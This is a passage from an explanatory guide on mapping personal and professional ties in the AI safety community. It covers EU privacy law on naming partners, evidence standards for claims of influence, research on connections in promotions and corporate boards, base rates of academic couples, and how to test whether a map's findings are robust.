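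AI safety is larger, but its members know a great deal about one another. A node for someone who worked at a particular lab, received a particular grant and sat on a particular board may fit only one person. Exposure can also harm people with no part in the dispute. Someone whose partner works at an AI company could be harassed by people angry with the company, and a broken promise of confidentiality could end a friendship or lead to someone losing their job.

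### European law on partners' names

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It may still apply to a map that replaces names with codes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the EU's highest court confirmed in September 2025 that coded data still counts as personal data in some circumstances.

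The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, including data about sexual orientation, political opinions and philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. Naming someone's partner usually reveals something about both people's sexual orientation. Labelling a person an effective altruist might also reveal a philosophical belief, although that is less certain.

The leading case on partners' names is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of certain publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests to an ethics commission, which then published most of each declaration online. The man who challenged the law ran an environmental nonprofit, according to a press release from the Court. The commission had found that he failed to file a declaration, and he argued that publishing one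 would be unlawful.

The judges accepted that publication could serve the legitimate aim of preventing corruption and conflicts of interest. But they ruled that naming the declarant's spouse, partner, close relatives or acquaintances online went further than strictly necessary. The commission could describe the relevant interests of "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" without naming that person. The commission had argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself, but the judges said a shortage of resources could not justify intruding on people's rights.

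They also listed the harms of publishing the declarations. Anyone in the world could read them, including people with no interest in corruption, and could piece together a detailed picture of a family's private life. Publication might also expose the people named to crime. The partners did not make public decisions themselves.

The Lithuanian forms did not ask about sexual orientation, but readers could deduce it from a partner's name. The judges also held that publishing data from which readers can deduce someone's orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Network mapping depends on this kind of deduction because it joins facts from separate sources.

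The ruling still allows some publication about officials' families. The judges said that a state may be justified in publishing which organisations an official and their unnamed partner belong to, if it publishes no more than necessary. The case for publication is stronger when the official has more power, especially over public money. By this reasoning, the head of an AI regulator would have to accept more scrutiny than a junior researcher at a nonprofit.

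The case concerned a government website, so it does not directly decide what a newspaper or university may print. The GDPR requires each member state to reconcile privacy with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic writing, and the exemptions vary by country. A newspaper can usually best justify naming a couple when the relationship is relevant to how one of them uses a public position.

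Researchers can also rely on national or EU laws that permit the use of sensitive data for research, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes and collecting only what the study needs. These laws help more with analysing private ties than with publishing them. Other exceptions apply when people have given explicit consent or have clearly made the facts about themselves public. If one partner writes about a relationship in a blog post, that does not necessarily mean the other partner has made it public too.

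The EU is revising the GDPR, but the parts that matter most here look fairly stable. The European Commission dropped a plan to change the treatment of sensitive data before publishing its proposals in November 2025, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its position.

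The GDPR can also apply to a map-maker outside Europe who monitors people inside it. American law gives publishers much more freedom, particularly with facts from public court records. But a lawful map can still do needless harm, so the court's question of whether a name is necessary is worth asking in any country.

### What to record and what to publish

Before naming a personal tie, a map-maker should be able to fill in four fields: source, date, status and public role. The source should be one of the people concerned, a court, or an established news outlet. The status shows whether the people have confirmed the tie, whether anyone disputes it and whether it has ended. The entry for Zilis and Musk might look like this:

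| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tie | Parents of the same children |
| Source | Name-change petition, 2022; testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, 2026 |
| Date | From 2021 |
| Status | Confirmed by both; continuing |
| Public role | She was on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023; he co-founded OpenAI and started a competitor in 2023 |

The entry leaves out the children's names and the medical details from the trial, because neither helps explain the link to OpenAI. A tie should stay off the published map if the map-maker cannot fill in every field. A friendship between two junior researchers would normally be left off for lack of a public role, even if both had mentioned it online.

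Ties that fail this test can still contribute to group statistics, which can be published without naming anyone. A map-maker could report that 12 of 150 survey respondents at nonprofits lived with or were married to someone at an AI company. A confidential survey could measure how often two people with a personal tie also have a working one, which would show how many personal ties a map based on grants and jobs is likely to miss.

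Totals can still reveal an individual's ties when they are small or when readers can compare them. If a report lists six personal ties for all of an organisation's staff and five for everyone except the director, readers can work out that the director has the sixth. Statistical offices often withhold counts below a threshold such as five or ten, and a map-maker can do the same or combine the counts for several organisations.

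Exact centrality scores can also leak information about confidential ties. Suppose a map-maker publishes the nine-person network without the marriage but adds that one confidential tie would lower the funder's betweenness from 16 to 3. A reader could test each of the 22 untied pairs and find that only nine produce a score of 3. Reporting only that the score falls by more than half would leave 16 possible pairs.

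## Judging what a tie shows and reporting the result

An entry like the one for Zilis and Musk establishes that two people have a connection. The political argument about AI safety is mostly about whether such connections changed a grant, a hire or a policy. To support that claim, a critic has to show four things:

1. The tie existed at the time of the decision.
2. It gave someone an opportunity to influence the decision.
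3. It affected the decision.
4. Without the tie, the decision would have been different.

A tie can affect a decision without changing its outcome. For example, a grant-maker might read a friend's proposal first and more favorably, but would have funded the same proposal from a stranger.

The dates alone rule out some published chains of ties, such as one that ran from the FTX Future Fund to a director who joined Longview after the fund had dissolved. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is much stronger evidence of a tie.

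| Step | Evidence that would support it | The 2017 grant |
|---|---|---|
| The tie existed at the time | Dates for the tie and the decision | Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties when it explained the grant |
| It gave an opportunity | A role in the decision, or access to someone who had one | Two OpenAI researchers advised the funder and lived with its executive director |
| It affected the decision | Minutes, messages, testimony or a stated reason | Partial: the funder relied largely on unnamed technical advisers |
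| The decision would otherwise have differed | Similar decisions made without the tie | Unknown |

Centrality scores cannot support the argument beyond the second step. A funder with high betweenness is well placed to pass on information or withhold it, but the score is the same whether or not the funder ever does either.

### Why connected applicants do better

The obvious test for influence is to compare the success rates of connected and unconnected people. For example, a funder might have 500 applicants, 100 of whom know one of its investigators.

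| | Strong applicants | Weaker applicants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know an investigator | 56 of 80 funded | 4 of 20 funded | 60% |
| Know nobody | 56 of 80 funded | 64 of 320 funded | 30% |

Applicants who know an investigator are twice as likely to get a grant, because strong applicants are more likely to have met one. The funder shows no favouritism, since it funds 70% of strong applicants and 20% of weaker ones whether or not they know an investigator.

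An outsider who cannot observe the applicants' quality cannot tell this from bias. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that the problem is general. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. In observational data, its effects mix with those of influence and of people's own traits, and separating them takes strong assumptions.

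*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates this with two invented students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured. The injuries then change their weight, and an observer might think one had influenced the other. Similarly, two spouses who both campaign for AI regulation may have met because they already agreed. Shared surroundings could also explain their agreement, for example if both changed their minds after the same alarming incident at work.

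In Spain's system of academic promotions, a lottery assigned evaluators to committees, so chance decided whether a candidate faced someone they knew. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) compared the results of about 30,000 candidacies. Having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the committee helped a candidate about as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker link, such as an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped about a quarter as much.

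Connections can help candidates because evaluators favour people they know, or because evaluators know things about them that a CV leaves out. For advisers, colleagues and co-authors, Zinovyeva and Bagues found that bias outweighed any gain in information. In an earlier draft (2012), they reported the opposite for weak links. Candidates promoted with the help of a weak link later produced more research than other promoted candidates.

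Bramoullé and Huremović (2017) distinguish favouritism from private information without waiting to see how careers turn out. An evaluator with private information about connected candidates will sometimes promote one who looks weak on paper and reject one who looks strong. Decisions about connected candidates therefore look more random to an outsider who has only the CVs. Simple favouritism raises connected candidates' chances without adding this randomness.

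The Spanish results are the best reason to take personal ties in AI safety seriously, because they show that close ties can change specialists' decisions about other specialists. But Spain seldom enforced its conflict of interest rules, and a funder that makes investigators withdraw when they have a conflict might see a much smaller effect. A large funder could find out by randomly assigning some applications among qualified investigators, then using its internal lists of relationships to compare outcomes for applicants with and without ties to their investigator. That would be difficult in programmes where only one person understands the work.

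### The dispute over hidden conflicts

Critics within effective altruism argue that the social scene around AI safety, especially in Berkeley, is so small that grant-makers' friends and partners regularly apply for money or work for people who do. They say grant-makers also ask acquaintances about applicants, which favours friends of friends, and that outsiders can't see any of this. They also say the person with a conflict of interest often decides whether it matters.

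One of these critics thought that Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei had probably given Dario Amodei more influence on Open Philanthropy's views, and that it had raised the funder's opinion of Anthropic. This claim is about the third and fourth steps. The critic offered it as a reasonable belief and did not identify a decision that the marriage had changed.

People often reply that ordinary workplaces routinely manage couples. The couple tells the personnel department, which makes sure neither partner supervises the other. Executives who lose their jobs over a relationship have often broken a rule about disclosing it.

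Couples who work together are common. *Coworking couples and the similar jobs of dual-earner households* (2019) linked American census responses to employment records and found that 11 to 13% of couples with two earners shared an employer in 2000. New co-working couples were about ten times as likely to have been couples before they were colleagues as the reverse. Karnofsky fits this pattern, since he joined a company that his wife had co-founded.

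Holden Karnofsky reports to Jared Kaplan and not to his wife, Daniela Amodei, according to Mathews and Goldman. This is the standard workplace solution, but it does less when one spouse is the company's president. The reporting line doesn't show who sets his pay, or who prevails if the couple disagree about a safety rule. Anthropic has another safeguard at board level. It told investors that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of its directors, although Amodei chairs the board.

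The workplace model fits relationships between organisations less well. No personnel department covers both a funder and its grantees, so nobody has the authority to move one of the partners. In a small nonprofit, nobody can transfer away from the head of operations. When one partner has to leave, it tends to be the junior one, and often the woman. Workplaces also keep these disclosures confidential, so copying the model would reduce the conflicts without answering the complaint that outsiders cannot see them.

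Karnofsky wrote that some people infer from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue or approve of someone taking a particular job there. He called this reasoning unreliable and said it had been wrong in more than one case, but he accepted that the conflict of interest was important and might affect his views.

A map-maker could test the argument by comparing Anthropic's positions with those Karnofsky has taken publicly and with those of people who have similar backgrounds but no tie to the company. If he and the comparison group both agreed with Anthropic on eight issues out of ten, readers would learn nothing more about his opinions from the marriage. Karnofsky has said that the world would pause AI development if the choice were his. This counts against the idea that he simply promotes Anthropic's commercial interests, though it is his own account of his views.

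But a conflict of interest doesn't depend on agreement. Before Karnofsky joined Anthropic, a reader guessed that his wife's shares made him one of the people who would lose the most money from an AI pause. He replied that he believed the policies he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of those shares, and that his new role gave him no authority over grants. He also said that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, whatever happened to the equity. So his argument is a good reason not to attribute Anthropic's opinions to him, but it doesn't justify leaving the marriage off a map.

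### What happened on company boards

Researchers have studied the same problem in large companies, where stock exchanges require most directors to be independent. The usual definition of independence excludes directors with financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive, but it doesn't cover friendship. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) added social ties to the definition for America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005. This reduced the share of boards with an independent majority from 87% to 62%.

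Formal independence alone made no detectable difference to the chief executive's pay. Average pay was $12.8 million a year, and chief executives earned about $3.3 million less when most of their directors were both formally and socially independent. Boards with more social ties to the chief executive were also less likely to replace that person.

Hwang and Kim found that companies that paid their chief executives more because of these ties had slightly lower profitability over the next three years. This is evidence against an innocent explanation they considered, that complicated companies might need both a highly paid chief executive and a friendly board that gives advice. If that were the reason, the extra pay should not predict worse results.

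However, Hwang and Kim measured friendship indirectly, without asking anyone who their friends were. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two features from a list that included military service, university, region of birth, academic discipline and industry. A link through another director could also count as one of the two. About 25% of directors already met this test when a new chief executive arrived, and about 28% did by the third year. Many of the "ties" may therefore be coincidences, or the result of boards hiring people like themselves.

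This method is acceptable for estimating an average across many companies, but not for deciding whether two named researchers are friends. A map of AI safety that linked everyone from the same university and the same effective altruism group would contain many false ties.

Money may have similar effects even without friendship. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay when their company donated to charities connected with the directors who set that pay. The critics have a similar worry about evaluators who depend on donors with shares in AI companies.

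Ties can also help an organisation. Kim and Lu (2019), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that more ties between chief executives and their own senior managers were associated with better performance, but only in companies that outsiders found hard to learn about. They also found that when regulators made boards more independent, chief executives tended to end up with more ties to their senior managers. Similarly, if a funder banned grants to friends, its staff might rely more on friends as advisers.

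Together, these studies support the critics' view that formal rules can miss ties that matter. But they are weak evidence about the size or direction of any effect in AI safety, where most decisions are about grants and research, and outcomes are much harder to measure than profits.

### How common are couples in other fields?

Couples are common in academia, which is the best-studied point of comparison. The number of couples in AI safety may therefore not be remarkable in itself, though critics often treat it that way.

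The Clayman Institute, a gender research centre at Stanford, surveyed 9,043 full-time faculty at 13 leading American universities for *Dual-Career Academic Couples* and found that 36% had an academic partner. In *Does love in the ivory tower fix the leaky pipeline?*, Velicu, Fauvelais and colleagues (2026) report lower figures from a 2021 survey in Switzerland, about 30% of women and 24% of men.

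The American figure includes single people, who made up 13 or 14% of the sample, while the Swiss one covers only people in heterosexual relationships. Leaving out single people raises the American figure to about 42%, which widens the gap between the two. The groups also differ, since 43% of the Swiss respondents were doctoral students, and academic couples were more common among professors.

A third survey gives a lower American figure. *Leaving Academia* (Fisher, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports 16,292 responses from faculty, postdoctoral researchers and some other staff at 100 colleges and universities. It analyses 4,425 people whose partner was an academic or had meant to become one, but 955 of those partners were no longer pursuing an academic career. The remaining 3,470 people are about 21% of all respondents. The true share may be higher if the analysis left out people with incomplete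 answers.

The baseline therefore runs from about 21% to 42%, depending on who counts as an academic and whether single people are included. All these surveys may overstate the share, because people with an academic partner had more reason to answer questions about academic couples. Only about 15% of the people contacted in Switzerland replied, and 22.5% of those contacted for Fisher and colleagues' survey.

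None of these figures is a fair benchmark for couples within AI safety. An academic's partner could work at any university in any subject, whereas AI safety has perhaps one or two thousand people. If 36% of a field of 1,100 people had a partner in the field, that would be about 200 couples, which would be striking. The same percentage would be unremarkable if it included partners anywhere in technology or academia.

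### Choosing a comparison field

A map-maker who calls AI safety unusually close-knit needs another field to compare it with. That field should be about as old, as concentrated in a few cities, and as large, because density falls as a network grows. Blockchain design, which one of the Columbia students suggested for comparing co-authorship, is a reasonable candidate.

The map-maker should draw the boundaries of both communities by the same rule. Comparing the staff of AI safety nonprofits with everyone who has published on blockchains would make AI safety look more close-knit even if the two communities were equally close-knit. The map-maker also has to search for personal ties in the same way in both, which is harder because journalists have spent years investigating the private lives of people in AI.

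Suppose AI safety and another field each have 1,100 people and 100 couples. Press reports and public disclosures reveal half of the couples in AI safety but only one in twenty in the other field. The map-maker therefore finds 50 couples in AI safety and five in the other field, so AI safety appears to have ten times as many. The map-maker would avoid this error by asking a random sample in each field the same confidential questions and leaving press reports out of both counts.

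Nobody has published such a comparison. The evidence shows that AI safety contains some consequential personal ties, but not whether it has more of them than other fields.

### Reporting the result

Other people can check a map only if they can rebuild it, so the map-maker should publish the sources, the date of the data, a definition of each kind of tie, and an inclusion rule detailed enough for a stranger to apply. An appendix that lists borderline cases and explains each decision is more useful than a statement that the study covers "the AI safety community".

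The next step is to repeat the analysis under at least three boundaries, including one narrower than the main choice and one broader. These are best chosen before calculating anything, because a map-maker who tries ten boundaries could report only three that agree. Each version should appear both with and without personal ties, making at least six sets of results.

As an example of such a report, suppose a survey of the invented population of 100 movement members, lab staff and academics finds 20 personal ties between people who had no recorded tie. Three of these ties involve S, the lab employee with many contacts among movement members, and none involve R, the lab employee with many academic contacts.

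| Boundary | Density without personal ties | Density with them | R's degree | S's degree without personal ties | S's degree with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement members and lab staff | 0.182 | 0.195 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Lab staff and academics | 0.057 | 0.059 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Everyone | 0.068 | 0.072 | 14 | 12 | 15 |

(The example assumes that six of the 20 ties join two movement members, eight join a movement member and a lab employee, and two join lab colleagues. Academics are in the other four.)

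Density ranged from 0.057 to 0.195, and counting personal ties never raised it by more than 0.013 within one boundary. Density therefore depends far more on the boundary than on personal ties. The ranking depends on both. S leads on the first map and R on the second with or without personal ties, but on the map of everyone, S leads only when personal ties are counted.

A headline such as "S is better connected than R" would be true in three of the six versions. The report should give that count and the best and worst rank of anyone it names. The range between those ranks is not a confidence interval, because the three boundaries were chosen deliberately, not sampled at random.

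### How many hidden ties would change the answer?

Even a thorough search misses some personal ties. In a tipping-point test, researchers calculate how many missed ties would overturn a result and judge whether that many could plausibly exist.

The map of all 100 people has 337 ties among 4,950 possible pairs, a density of 0.068. A map-maker who wants to claim that the true density is below 0.10 should have a reason for choosing that threshold, such as the density of a comparison field. A density of 0.10 would require 0.10 × 4,950 = 495 ties, 158 more than the map has. The map records no tie for 4,950 − 337 = 4,613 pairs, so about 3.4% of these would need to have a hidden tie for the true density to reach 0.10.

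That is nearly half as many ties as the map already contains, though the share sounds small. Average degree would rise from 6.7 to 9.9, so the map-maker would have missed about three contacts per person. Whether this is plausible depends on the kind of tie. The next table shows the largest possible effect of each kind, assuming that no hidden tie duplicates a recorded one.

| Hidden ties | Number | New density |
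|---|---|---|
| 36 people have a partner among the 100 | 18 | 0.072 |
| Everyone has a partner among the 100 | 50 | 0.078 |
| Everyone lives in a house of four | 150 | 0.098 |
| Everyone has four unrecorded friends | 200 | 0.108 |

Marriages and partnerships could not overturn the claim even if all 100 people had paired off with one another. Shared houses would fall just short even if everyone lived with three people they had no other tie to, which is hard to believe. Friendships could overturn it if each person had about six friends in the population, assuming half of those friendships were with colleagues already on the map. That is quite possible in a sociable field, so the map-maker can claim that density is below 0.10 for work, partnership and housing, but not for friendship.

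The effect of hidden ties also depends on where they are. Only 114 pairs of movement members lack a tie. Adding all of those ties would connect every member to every other, but it would raise the density of the whole map to only 0.091. On these figures, secret relationships within the movement could not make the entire population dense, although they would greatly change a map of the movement alone.

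Rankings change much more easily. On the map of everyone, R has 14 ties and S has 12 when personal ties are left out, so three hidden ties for S would reverse their order. If 158 hidden ties were added at random between unconnected pairs, S would overtake R about 15% of the time. Betweenness can be even more sensitive to hidden ties, as the marriage between A2 and B2 showed in the nine-person network.

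The same test works for false ties. R's lead would disappear if two of R's 14 recorded ties were wrong. A map-maker who relied on old staff lists or unconfirmed accounts should also report how many false ties it would take to erase the lead.

### A checklist for someone else's map

- What question is the map supposed to answer, and does its boundary suit that question?
- Could a stranger apply the inclusion rule and get the same list of people?
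- Did the map-maker choose people by the very tie that the map then "finds"?
- Does each tie have a source and dates, and did all the ties in a chain exist at the same time?
- Which kinds of tie are missing, and are those ties likely to bridge separate groups?
- Do the main results survive a narrower and a broader boundary, with and without personal ties?
- How many missing or false ties would reverse the headline result?
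- If the map-maker calls the community unusually close, which other field did they search equally hard?
- If they claim influence, what evidence do they have that a particular decision would have been different?
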